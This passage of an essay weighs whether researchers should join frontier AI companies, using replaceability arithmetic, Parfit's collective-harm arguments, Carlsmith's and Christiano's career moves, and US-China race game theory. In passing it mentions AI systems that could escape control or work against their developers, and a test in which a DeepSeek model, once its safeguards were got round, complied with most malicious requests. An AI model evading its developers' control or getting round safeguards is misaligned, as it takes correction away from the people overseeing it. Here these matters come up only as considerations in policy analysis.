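In the last row, turning down the job leads to more deaths, because the company gets a more productive researcher instead. The older chemist made this argument to George. In the other rows, R is the least certain number, and the answer is proportional to it. For someone who thinks the 5,000 add five percentage points, every answer is five times as large.

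Taking a job can save lives on balance if it includes safety work. Suppose that 1,000 safety researchers together lower the risk by one percentage point. Each then accounts for 80,000 expected lives saved, and when a safety researcher declines a job, 0.145 of that benefit is lost, or 11,600 lives. On these figures, even a job that was five-sixths capability work and one-sixth safety work would save as many expected lives as it lost. But the result depends on how effective safety research is, and some of that research also makes models more useful and speeds up their development.

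A researcher who discounts the harm of capability work because someone else would do it must apply the same discount to the good done by safety work. The researcher can't consistently say that leaving would change nothing and that staying makes the world much safer, unless the replacement would be equally skilled but less cautious. That may well be true of some jobs, but the researcher needs some evidence about who else would apply.

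### When talent is scarce

The 95% figure is plausible for a job that hundreds of well-qualified people want, but much less so for the few researchers who invent new methods. Replaceability is therefore a better excuse for a junior engineer than for someone of Hinton's stature.

Salaries offer some evidence of how replaceable a researcher is. *Making Sense of the Death Race* puts an OpenAI researcher's salary at six to seven figures. A company might pay that much because its preferred candidate is far better than the next one, in which case the 95% figure is too high. Or it may have to outbid other frontier companies because few people can do the work. The replacement then leaves a vacancy at a competitor, which has to fill it.

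Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, called this the iteration effect. The simple calculation compares a worker with one replacement, whereas in reality each replacement sets off another. Suppose that half of all replacements come from other frontier jobs and that each is 95% as good as the person before. Declining then removes *x* workers from the field as a whole, where:

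*x* = 0.145 + (0.5 × 0.855 × *x*)

The solution is about 0.25, so the expected deaths avoided rise from 2,300 to roughly 4,100. If every replacement came from another frontier job, *x* would be 1, because the field would lose a whole worker even if the company filled its vacancy within a week. If most replacements came from universities or ordinary software firms, the simple calculation would be nearly right. As AI systems take over more of the research, companies may also need fewer people of any kind, which would make each one easier to do without.

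### Speed as a harm in itself

Even if superintelligence is inevitable, the risk may also depend on when it arrives. Hubinger said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. If more time would help researchers find one, anyone who makes superintelligence arrive sooner adds to the danger.

In the worked example, suppose that superintelligence is certain to arrive, that 5,000 workers would take five years to build it, and that progress is proportional to their number. Removing 0.145 of a worker for the whole period delays it by about 76 minutes. If each year of delay would lower the risk of extinction by a fifth of a percentage point, that delay would avoid about 2,300 expected deaths, the same as before. So R is not zero merely because superintelligence is certain to arrive. The argument must also assume that superintelligence would arrive just as soon and be just as dangerous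 without the researcher.

That premise could still hold for some people, since a company well behind the leaders may not affect the date at all. A delay may be worth little if nobody uses the time for safety work, and it postpones whatever good the technology would do. But these last two points are about the value of a delay, and anyone who relies on them has given up the claim that their work makes no difference.

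### When thousands reason the same way

If all 5,000 workers do the original calculation, each accepts responsibility for 0.145 of a worker. That totals 725 workers and 11.6 million expected deaths, but the whole group adds 80 million. Nobody counts the other 68 million, because each person has assigned them to a replacement.

This is possible because the 0.9 chance of replacement applies only when one person declines and everyone else carries on. If the thousand or so employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" all left in the same week, the companies could hardly replace nine in ten of them with people 95% as good. The pool of replacements would be even smaller if the people in it also had doubts about the work.

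Parfit described the same pattern with two gunmen who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither makes the victim worse off, given what the other does, but Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly. He proposed that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it causes none by itself. On this view, being part of a large group doesn't make people less responsible, though they often feel it does.

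Parfit later changed his mind about the principle. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he argued that we never need to appeal to the effects of what a group does. Each person should do whatever has the best expected results, given what others are likely to do. He compared people in such cases to walkers in a flat valley who could all reach higher ground together, although no single step by any one of them leads uphill. The group may then be acting wrongly even though each member is acting rightly. This argument is the best philosophical support for a researcher who stays, because it contradicts the complaint that 5,000 people can't all be innocent.

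Asking "What if everyone did that?" doesn't refute the researcher's argument either. Glover thought the question was either redundant or dangerous. If it includes all the relevant circumstances, it becomes "What if everyone took such jobs when an equally good replacement was waiting?", and the answer is the same as for one person. If it leaves out what others will do, relying on it can lead to disaster. A country facing armed enemies might disarm because the world would be better if everyone did, and be destroyed.

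But other people's choices are not completely fixed. Glover used the term "spirals" for cases where the number of people doing something affects how many others join them, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. Resignations might work like this, with each making the next a little easier. Nobody can predict where a spiral will start or how fast it will grow, so a careful calculation has to include some chance of one. A spiral of resignations could also do harm if the most cautious people left first and those who remained cared less about safety.

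Even if no single resignation would matter, a researcher who decides to stay still has other duties. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit wrote that someone who has chosen the best act available to one person should still ask whether a group could do better by acting together, and ought to persuade the group to do so if they can. A researcher who stays because others would carry on therefore has a strong reason to help bring about an agreement that everyone will slow down. Signing the July letter was a small step in that direction, and so was Marks's public reply to Coxon.

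## "A careful company at the frontier is better than a careless one"

Anthropic argues that a company afraid of AI can do good by building it. This goes further than saying that someone else would do the work anyway, which is only a claim to do no harm. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, calls the company's approach "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to developers who care less about safety. Individual researchers reason similarly about their own jobs. But either argument can be right when the other is wrong, since a researcher might do useful safety work at a harmful company or speed up the race at a well-meaning one.

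### What Anthropic hopes to gain

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic bases its founding argument mainly on the needs of research. It thinks safety researchers need to study large models, partly because some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods also need capable models to work. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, who learns little if they argue badly. Researchers have to see how well each method works as models grow, because the models they worry about most don't exist yet. Anthropic also expects that if large models are very dangerous, only work on large models could prove it.

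Anthropic admitted that this creates a conflict. Its research could speed up the arrival of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying outdated systems. At first it leaned towards caution. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research, but released it only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic also generally kept its capability research unpublished to avoid speeding up the field.

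The company planned for the possibility that nobody can make superintelligence safe. Its role would then be to gather evidence that safety techniques don't work and "to sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions could prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. Governments may well listen to a leading developer when they would ignore an outsider. But the developer would have to announce that its own business could not continue safely, and many people already dismiss such warnings as marketing.

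In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes a middle way between building AI recklessly and leaving it to authoritarian powers. He argues that if one company builds carefully and still succeeds commercially, others will have to compete with it on safety, which he calls a "race to the top".

In October 2026, Amodei defended this strategy against Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had listed recent actions by Anthropic that he thought looked like ordinary racing. These included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to accelerate AI research, and a revised safety policy that dropped the company's commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally. Amodei replied with examples of steps that had cost Anthropic money, such as supporting a California law on frontier AI, filtering biological questions very strictly, delaying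 its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He added that the forces behind a race to the top are "hugely more effective" if the company is at the frontier. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz covers the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

These steps are good evidence that Anthropic will give up some revenue for safety, but weaker evidence for a race to the top, which requires competitors to behave better as a result. Of these steps, only the California law obviously constrains other companies, and it does so by force of law. In September, Amodei also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have. He called on governments to require the same of its competitors, so he evidently doesn't expect all of them to do it voluntarily.

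The aims also require different positions in the race. A company can study strong models while a few months behind the leader, but it needs more commercial influence to set industry standards. Bau (2026), in *Dario's Weird Race to the Top*, summarises Amodei's argument as a case for building the most powerful AI first, which goes beyond what Anthropic wrote in 2023. But Calvin's list also includes the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded that this and two other items could have been handled better. If Anthropic needs to lead, it can no longer limit its effect on the race by holding back, as it did in 2022.

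### Why Joe Carlsmith joined

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, where he led a team that studied the risks of advanced AI. In November 2025 he left to help Anthropic design Claude's character and the document now called its constitution. He explained the decision in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), which is unusually direct about the case against it.

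He puts the probability that the technology will destroy "the entire future of the human species" in double digits. He thinks Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing that outcome or playing an important part in it, and that everyone who chooses to work there should face this. He also does not think Anthropic or anyone else has an adequate plan. As he sees it, developers can hope either that aligning superintelligence needs no great scientific advance or that weaker AI systems will make the advance for them. But those systems might be unreliable or work against their developers. People would find it increasingly hard to check the results, and they could not learn by trial and error from a failure that ended civilisation.

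Carlsmith doesn't believe that better medicine or economic growth currently justifies the gamble of trying to build superintelligence. He suggests that even a selfish person would probably do better to wait at least a few years while safety research improves. The only viable justification he sees is that someone else might build it anyway. One reader commented that his essay reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic.

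His position is consistent, because what the world should allow is a separate question from what one person or company should do while the world allows it. He thinks a wiser world would forbid every company, including Anthropic, from developing superintelligence at present, but it doesn't follow that Anthropic should shut down alone.

Carlsmith also considers whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. Some decision theories recommend holding back if the others reason as you do, since your choice and theirs will tend to match. He replies that some developers say they would go ahead whatever anyone else did, so they would not match Anthropic's restraint. This is a reasonable answer for those developers, but it doesn't justify Anthropic in refusing to cooperate with companies that would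 slow down if Anthropic did.

Carlsmith's reasons for taking this particular job are more modest. He takes seriously the objection that most of the danger may come from AI systems that ignore their instructions, however well those are written. But he thinks an obedient system could also cause a catastrophe if its instructions were bad, as King Midas suffered from getting exactly what he wished for. The wording might also matter when a system neither clearly obeys nor clearly defies its instructions, or when people try to use AI to seize power. He thought his background suited him to the work and expected to learn a lot about how companies build these systems. He was not confident that Anthropic was the best place for him, but he thought it was plausible enough to try.

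### The objections he answers

The first objection is that frontier companies do more harm than good by intensifying the race, so nobody should work for them. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world on balance, though he is less sure than he would like to be. It can publish safety research on frontier models, demonstrate alarming model behaviour and support regulation, and he thinks this outweighs what it adds to the race. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. In a footnote, he warns that this test can mislead unless one also imagines what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He is also wary of any argument that relies on the company doing the right thing when that would cripple its business, which may be when it matters most.

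His second answer is that his own work could be worthwhile even if the company as a whole did harm. He accepts that an employee by default adds to whatever the employer is doing, but he thinks a particular job can work against it, and gives Hubinger's safety work at Anthropic as an example. He bases his view that it is morally permissible to do good work inside a harmful institution mostly on a strong intuition that some people he knows are right to do so. Researchers who make the models more powerful can't easily use this answer because their work speeds up the race, so they need the company itself to be good for the world.

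Other critics think that people worried about AI should focus on restraining its development, and that they can do this better from outside the companies that would resist it. Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important. But many slowdown plans are meant to buy time for safety research, which somebody still has to do. A company can also help bring about a slowdown by sharing evidence of danger.

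Carlsmith has less to say about the concentration of safety researchers at Anthropic, which could encourage groupthink, discourage criticism of the company and leave too much depending on one organisation. He sees some benefit in having colleagues who share his concerns and thinks his particular job is better done there, but otherwise says he is "biting the bullet". As with the 5,000 workers in the earlier example, each newcomer adds only slightly to the problem, so people can each make a defensible choice and together still leave governments and independent organisations short of expertise.

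Before accepting the job, he negotiated how freely he could speak. Anthropic has to approve what he publishes about his work there. He keeps the communications team informed but can write about anything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. Since joining, he has published *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* on those terms, so he has room to discuss policies that would constrain his employer. Readers can't tell from it what he might have written without those terms. He acknowledged that social pressure could restrict him too, and said he would treat a serious loss of freedom to write as a strong reason to leave.

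Working at Anthropic could also change Carlsmith's beliefs. He had already published many of his views, so outsiders can compare them with his later ones, and he planned to stay in contact with people who disagree with the company. He would not rule out moving closer to his colleagues' views, because he might learn something. That is fair, but people whose opinions shift under social pressure usually also think they have learned something.

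In the essay he says he will try to arrange his finances so that he can afford to leave Anthropic and can afford for its shares to fall. In the discussion under *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a reader asked why he would accept shares at all, when his work might lead him to conclude that a model was unsafe. He agreed that the conflict of interest was real, especially for decisions such as dropping out of the race. But he said the sum was too large to turn down casually, since he could donate much of it and also cared about security, freedom and having a family. He decided to accept the shares for now and reconsider later. Another Anthropic employee wrote that the value of their shares had almost no influence on what they argued for inside the company. A reader replied that people don't notice everything that influences them.

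Finally, Carlsmith's arrival might make Anthropic look safer than he thinks it is. He wrote the essay partly to prevent this. He says that he worries more about misalignment than the typical Anthropic employee, that he might have pushed harder for regulation, and that the company was wrong to use secret agreements forbidding former staff to criticise it. He admits that joining still endorses the company to some degree, since he would feel less comfortable at some of its competitors. The essay will correct the impression only for people who read it, and many more will hear only that someone well known for worrying about AI risk took a job there.

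### If the first company can stop all the others

It is much more important for a careful company to win if the first company to reach superintelligence could stop everyone else from reaching it. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, Goedecke says that lots of AI researchers believe this could happen, but gives no figures. They think recursive self-improvement could quickly turn a small lead into an enormous one. The winner's system might then hack competitors, persuade them to give up or even attack their data centres with drones.

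Someone who holds this belief and thinks they can align a superintelligence has a reason to work as fast as possible. The ability to align it is essential, because a company that builds superintelligence first without solving alignment would itself cause the disaster. Coming first is therefore worth much less to anyone who shares Hubinger's and Carlsmith's view that Anthropic lacks an adequate plan for alignment.

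A company that could halt all its competitors would also have frightening power. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei ranked AI companies as the "next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments, because they control data centres, frontier models and the expertise to use them, and can influence enormous numbers of people. Carlsmith thinks that no private company should be able to impose this kind of risk on everyone, and that ideally no single government should either. Competitors who expect the winner to shut them down also have a strong reason to hurry. Amodei's race to the top assumes nearly the opposite, that several companies stay close enough to learn from one another's safeguards.

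### What Paul Christiano joined

Goedecke notes that Paul Christiano was the main advocate of a slower takeoff, in which no company gets so far ahead so suddenly. In September 2026, according to the OpenAI Foundation, Christiano joined the board of the Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and its Safety and Security Committee. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's own board. His role is oversight, and he will not build models, though the move is often described as joining OpenAI, and Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) says he joined its "nonprofit safety team".

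In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) estimates a 4% risk over the next year and a 15% risk over the next three, apparently of catastrophic loss of control, whether or not most people die. Fortune (2023) quoted him giving a 10% to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die, with no deadline. The two estimates cover different outcomes and periods, so comparing them doesn't establish how much his view has changed. But he now thinks that the six months after AI fully automates AI research could bring more progress in algorithms than nearly a decade has brought so far.

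He says that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that by joining he is neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices. He joined because he thinks OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He thinks reaching an acceptable level would require coordination within and between countries, but a single developer can still improve its safeguards, slow down when necessary and share evidence about the danger.

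The value of his position depends on what the committee can do. Fortune (2025) reported that the four-person committee, led by the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, could halt the release of systems it found unsafe. A reader of Christiano's statement quoted an agreement with California's attorney general that gives the committee this power even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow a release. Another reader objected that most of the extinction risk comes from training models and running them inside the company. The quoted clause lets the committee require other safety measures, but it mentions halting only releases. That is a serious limitation if the main fear is recursive self-improvement, which needs no public release.

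Christiano says he holds no OpenAI shares, so he avoids one of Carlsmith's problems, but he has others. He advises the US government's centre for testing frontier models, and he will now recuse himself there from everything involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations, so the government loses some of his expertise. One critic resigned from Constellation, a community of AI safety researchers, because of Christiano's influence on its strategy. The critic argued that AI companies had captured the safety movement and that joining OpenAI would make Christiano less willing to speak honestly about them. Another reader pointed out that Christiano had never publicly mentioned the agreement not to criticise OpenAI that he signed when he left in 2021. He confirmed this and gave a long explanation, which the reader found reasonable. The agreement still matters, because a director who can't stop something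 dangerous may only be able to warn the public.

### The founders who added a competitor

Critics of Anthropic's strategy argue that people who feared a race made it faster. Anthropic says that several members of its founding team worked out in 2019 how predictably AI improves with more computing power and data, and that the team led the effort to train GPT-3, an early large language model, at OpenAI. Anthropic's founders then started a company that needed money, chips and researchers to keep up with OpenAI. By June 2026, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard had called Anthropic the top lab in a post quoted by Willison (2026). He complained that it was using its best model for frontier research, which advances the frontier and widens its lead over everyone else.

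*The MisAnthropic Statement*, published in November 2026, makes a similar charge. It says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first". Its signatories include the Center for AI Safety, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Guillaume Verdon, who is known for wanting AI to advance faster, also signed it. The signatories therefore don't all object to fast AI development, but they share a distrust of Anthropic and its safety branding.

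Whether adding a careful company helps depends on how much safer it is, how likely it is to win and what it does to everyone else. Suppose that the first superintelligence settles the outcome. Then:

Change in the risk of disaster = *e* − (*w* × *d*)

Here *w* is the careful company's chance of building superintelligence first, *d* is how much safer its superintelligence would be than a competitor's, and *e* is how much its presence raises the risk from every developer, including itself. If the company has a one-in-three chance of building it first and its version would be 10 percentage points safer, it lowers the risk by 3.3 points. If it also speeds up the race enough to make every developer 4 points more dangerous, the overall risk rises by 0.7 points, even though the company is safer than its competitors.

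These numbers are invented, but they show where people disagree. Amodei thinks his company's example raises standards elsewhere. That could make *e* negative, in which case Anthropic would help even if it never won. Critics think *e* is large and positive. Carlsmith's pessimism bears on *d*, because if every developer is relying on luck or on help from AI, the most careful may be only slightly safer than the rest.

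The formula is too favorable to Anthropic if the first superintelligence doesn't stop the others. Suppose a careless company's system has a 30% chance of causing disaster and a careful company's has a 20% chance. If both companies build their systems and the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 44%. The careful company has raised the danger from 30% to 44%, unless its system can protect people from the other one or its example makes the other company safer.

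Carlsmith concedes that Anthropic's researchers, including Amodei, played a meaningful part in accelerating AI. Some early investors seem to have understood that the company would not push the frontier forward, and he thinks breaking such a commitment would be bad. But he takes Anthropic's costly early steps to hold back as a sign that its reluctance was sincere, and argues that giving up a sincere reluctance is different from breaking a promise. The episode still suggests that good intentions at a safety-minded company can give way under competition.

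Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how carefully developers train, inspect and restrain their systems, so it matters who the developers are. He rejects the comparison to rolling dice, where the odds are fixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Careful work can surely prevent some accidents, but Hubinger and Carlsmith are much less confident that it can control a superintelligence.

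Someone deciding whether to join Anthropic today has to ask only what one more employee would change, since the company already exists. A safety researcher might make Anthropic's systems safer, and other companies' systems too if Anthropic publishes the results. A pretraining researcher makes Anthropic more likely to win the race but also speeds it up, and so has to trust that the company will use its lead well.

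## "Democracies must build it before China does"

Amodei's "race to the top" depends on companies competing for the same recruits and customers. It has little influence on Chinese developers, so he makes a separate argument about them.

Amodei gives the fullest version of this argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He asks readers to imagine "a country of geniuses in a datacenter," made up of 50 million AI systems, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and much faster than people. If only one government's armed forces had such systems, he thinks other states could hardly defend themselves. Nuclear weapons might not deter it, because AI could help find the submarines that carry them, or because a takeover through surveillance and propaganda might never reach a point where using them made sense. Other states could use drones to counter its drones, but only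 if they had comparable AI. Recursive self-improvement might also make the leader's advantage permanent.

Amodei also fears what governments could do at home. Autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Obedient AI would remove that limit, so even a stable balance of power could leave whole populations under governments they could never overthrow. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among dangerous actors because it combines advanced AI with autocracy and a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies come second because they could use the same tools against their own citizens.

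In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei wrote that a nation three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. He wants democracies to deny China chips and chipmaking equipment so that they have a buffer to "spend" on building AI more carefully while staying ahead, instead of going as fast as they can. By September he wanted developers to slow down, and thought that even an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. But in November he still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build AI first.

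Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had made much the same case in *Situational Awareness*, a long essay from June 2024. He argued that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, that American companies guarded their secrets badly, and that the government would be running the project by about 2027 or 2028. He too wanted democracies to have a lead they could partly give up for safety if they had to, and he said so before Amodei called for a slowdown.

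The Trump administration, like researchers who make this argument, treats AI as a contest with China, and by May 2026 the White House science office had issued a memo about Chinese companies copying American models. But *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) notes that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. Worried researchers have a harder time justifying a race than someone who sees little danger, because they have to show that losing to China would be bad enough to justify risking everyone's life.

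### The race as a two-player game

Suppose America and China each choose whether to pace or race. Higher numbers are better, and America's comes first.

| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America paces | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| America races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose that if China slows down, America gets a payoff of 5 by racing and 4 by slowing down, and that if China races, America gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing down. America does better by racing in both cases. China faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2, when they could each have had 4 by slowing down. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applied the term to both companies and countries in July 2026. An agreement to slow down helps only if something stops each side from breaking it.

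The 5 assumes that the winner controls what it builds. Suppose a lone racer gets only 3, because an uncontrolled system would harm the winner too:

| | China paces | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America paces | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| America races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now each country does better by pacing if the other paces, and by racing if the other races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only if neither runs off after a hare. If America thinks China will pace with probability *p*, pacing is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Pacing is better only when *p* is above two-thirds, which is a lot of trust to place in a rival without inspections.

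A high extinction estimate moves the game towards this second form. Let *r* be the extra risk of extinction that a lone racer creates, compared with both sides pacing. If extinction counts as 0, the same as defeat, the lone racer's expected payoff is 5 × (1 − *r*), which falls below 4 once *r* passes 20% and reaches 3 at 40%. Many people would say extinction is far worse than losing to China. If it counts as −15, the expected payoff is 5 − 20*r*, and pacing becomes better once *r* passes 5%. So two people who agree about the risk can still disagree about racing because they differ on how much worse extinction is than defeat.

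Carlsmith makes the case for the stag hunt in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country rushes and builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, you have good reason to rush too. But if it is holding back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk. To justify that, you would have to value a world your country led at least 1.8 times as much as one that neither country dominated (0.9 ÷ 0.5). If the risks were 5% and 1% instead of 50% and 10%, valuing it about 4% more would be enough.

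A researcher who rates extinction risk as high therefore has less reason than a sceptic to race if China is pacing. If China is racing, the argument for racing can still hold at a high estimate, unless a second reckless project would add so much danger that both countries racing is worse than China racing alone. In that case, the 2 in the second table would fall below 0, and pacing would be the better choice whatever China did.

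But how the governments act depends on what they believe. Carlsmith points out that a government that doesn't believe in the danger may race whatever the other side does, and may not even want an agreement. A researcher's fear doesn't turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt unless officials in both capitals come to share it.

### Why rivalry makes racers less careful

The game above treats racing as a single choice, but racers also decide how many precautions to take. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled that decision in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 working paper. The teams in their model differ in ability, and each chooses a level of safety between 0, which makes disaster certain if that team wins, and 1, which rules it out. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins. A team's "enmity" measures how much it minds losing,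 from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if it thinks a rival's safe victory would be as bad as a disaster.

For two teams that know each other's abilities, the result is simple:

Winner's level of safety = lead ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader can't raise its safety level above 0.2 without making the other team prefer to cut its own precautions and overtake. That leaves an 80% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity lowers the chance to 60%, and at an enmity of 0.2 it falls to zero.

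This supports Amodei's idea of a buffer, because a longer lead allows more caution. But it also implies that if a campaign for a longer lead doubled the enmity along with the lead, the chance of disaster would stay the same. Armstrong and his colleagues also found that adding teams can increase the danger and, more surprisingly, that letting teams know more about one another's abilities can too. The teams in their model can't negotiate or inspect each other, so the model offers little evidence about how well an agreement would work.

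Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, warns that in a neck-and-neck race companies would feel more pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments might avoid regulation for fear of falling behind. It concludes that America should lengthen its lead. Someone more worried about hostility between the two countries could accept the same warning but put more effort into negotiation.

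### What frontier staff think about China

Of the 70 comments that akrolsmir saved with the July letter's signatures, a few mention China or an international race. They show that people who signed the same letter disagree about China, but not how common each view is.

Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, thinks American companies could coordinate fairly easily. He is much more worried about an arms race with China, in which he expects people to take "terribly excessive safety risks". He compares this to the Manhattan Project going ahead with its first nuclear test despite fears that it would set fire to the atmosphere. The physicists had calculated that such a fire was practically impossible, but nobody can do a similar calculation for superintelligence.

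Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wants America to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance. He would accept an enforceable international slowdown that gave no advantage to countries that stayed out. Michael Thiessen, a software engineer at Google, writes that China "has indicated a desire to collaborate on safety and governance" and that America should work with it. Even if Moore and Thiessen agreed on every number in the tables, they could still disagree about *p*, the chance that China would pace.

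Two other commenters suggest that people can change that chance. Jeff Klingner of Google says coordination becomes possible once people in each country see that those in the other also want to slow down. Chang Sun of OpenAI warns that if everyone moves as fast as possible out of fear of everyone else, they will make dangerous trade-offs. Coxon's remark to Axios about "excessive paranoia of China" fits this warning, though it was a tentative impression and he didn't say how much fear would be reasonable.

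### How far behind China is

In May 2026, Anthropic estimated that the best American systems were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, but said the figure was uncertain. It thought tighter controls could extend the lead to 12 to 24 months by 2028. Even that would be well short of the three years in Amodei's comparison with swordsmen and Marines. With a lead of several months, American developers could slow down for safety by only that long before Chinese developers caught up.

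The gap in computing power is much larger. Anthropic cites an analysis that projected Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Another study it cites estimates that if America tightened its restrictions, it would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Testifying for Anthropic in the US Senate, Chhabra (2025) said the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap was access to advanced chips and the tools to make them.

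Chinese companies have stayed close despite this. Anthropic attributes their progress to talent, smuggled chips, rented access to American chips in other countries, and "distillation attacks", in which a company opens thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect a model's answers and trains its own model on them. Prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, so the smuggling is not trivial. It is harder to say how much of China's progress depends on each of these, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer because it competes with Chinese companies.

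If Anthropic is right, its evidence also weakens part of Amodei's argument. He wrote in January that if democracies stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". But companies that depend on American chips and copy American models would surely slow down if new American models stopped appearing. An American capability researcher may therefore be helping Chinese companies advance as well as staying ahead of them. If chips matter most, the size of the lead depends much more on export policy than on whether one more researcher takes a job.

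A unilateral pause would still eventually erase America's lead. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a country with one-eleventh of America's computing power would catch up with a paused America in about 28 months. The estimate's margin of error is 5 to 14 months per halving, which gives a range of 17 months to four years. Progress might slow if the leaders stopped publishing or selling new models, or speed up as AI takes over more research. On these figures, America could probably keep its lead through a short pause alone, but not through a pause of a decade.

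Anthropic also argues that Chinese developers are less careful. It says only 3 of 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In a US government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The test shows a serious difference in protection against misuse, but it is much weaker evidence about who could control a superintelligence. Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan for that yet either.

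That gap troubles even critics who accept much of the argument. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a small lead in AI models would turn into military domination, and why America would still control an AI powerful enough to make industry, energy and alliances irrelevant. The Toda Peace Institute similarly objects to Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies because a catastrophic loss of control would not spare its members. Which country builds superintelligence matters much less to someone who thinks it would probably escape its makers' control.

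Some people who promote the race don't share the fear of extinction. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper ad telling Trump that America "must win the AI war". The investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay against safety regulation, called Chinese domination the greatest risk of AI. Their interests don't make the argument false, but a worried researcher who relies on it should notice that it also helps people who want fewer safeguards.

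### Whether China would agree to slow down

China's response to Amodei's September essay was hostile. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the commerce ministry called the essay further proof that America was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while trying to slow China down and widen America's lead. Xiang's description is accurate, since Amodei wants both safety talks and export controls. Anthropic argues that a large American lead makes productive talks more likely.

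Less than two weeks later, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) says the summit produced no major breakthroughs and that China's one-page statement gave few details. During the visit, Xi Jinping said that AI must develop under human control. This gives some support to Thiessen's claim that China is interested in cooperation, and Trump was more inclined than Xi to dismiss the danger. But a channel for reporting incidents doesn't limit how fast anyone builds AI, and Xi's statement is compatible with building it quickly.

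Verification would be hard even if both governments wanted a limit. Inspectors could look for large data centres, but Carlsmith points out that secret work on algorithms is much harder to find. He also sees a problem with letting development resume, because an international body would have to examine a country's most valuable technical secrets to judge whether its next system was safe, and America would expect some of those secrets to reach China. He still thinks a large coalition could hold back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years.

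Export controls might make such an agreement easier or harder to reach. A country kept in second place gains less from pacing than the leader does. In the stag hunt above, if China's payoff from mutual pacing fell from 4 to 2.5, China would do better by racing alone for 3, and America could no longer expect it to pace. But a shortage of chips also makes it harder for China to win by racing, which might reduce that 3 by even more. America could find out by offering China some chips in return for inspections of the data centres that use them. Amodei rules this out because he thinks America should not sell China any advanced chips.

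## "The benefits justify the risk"

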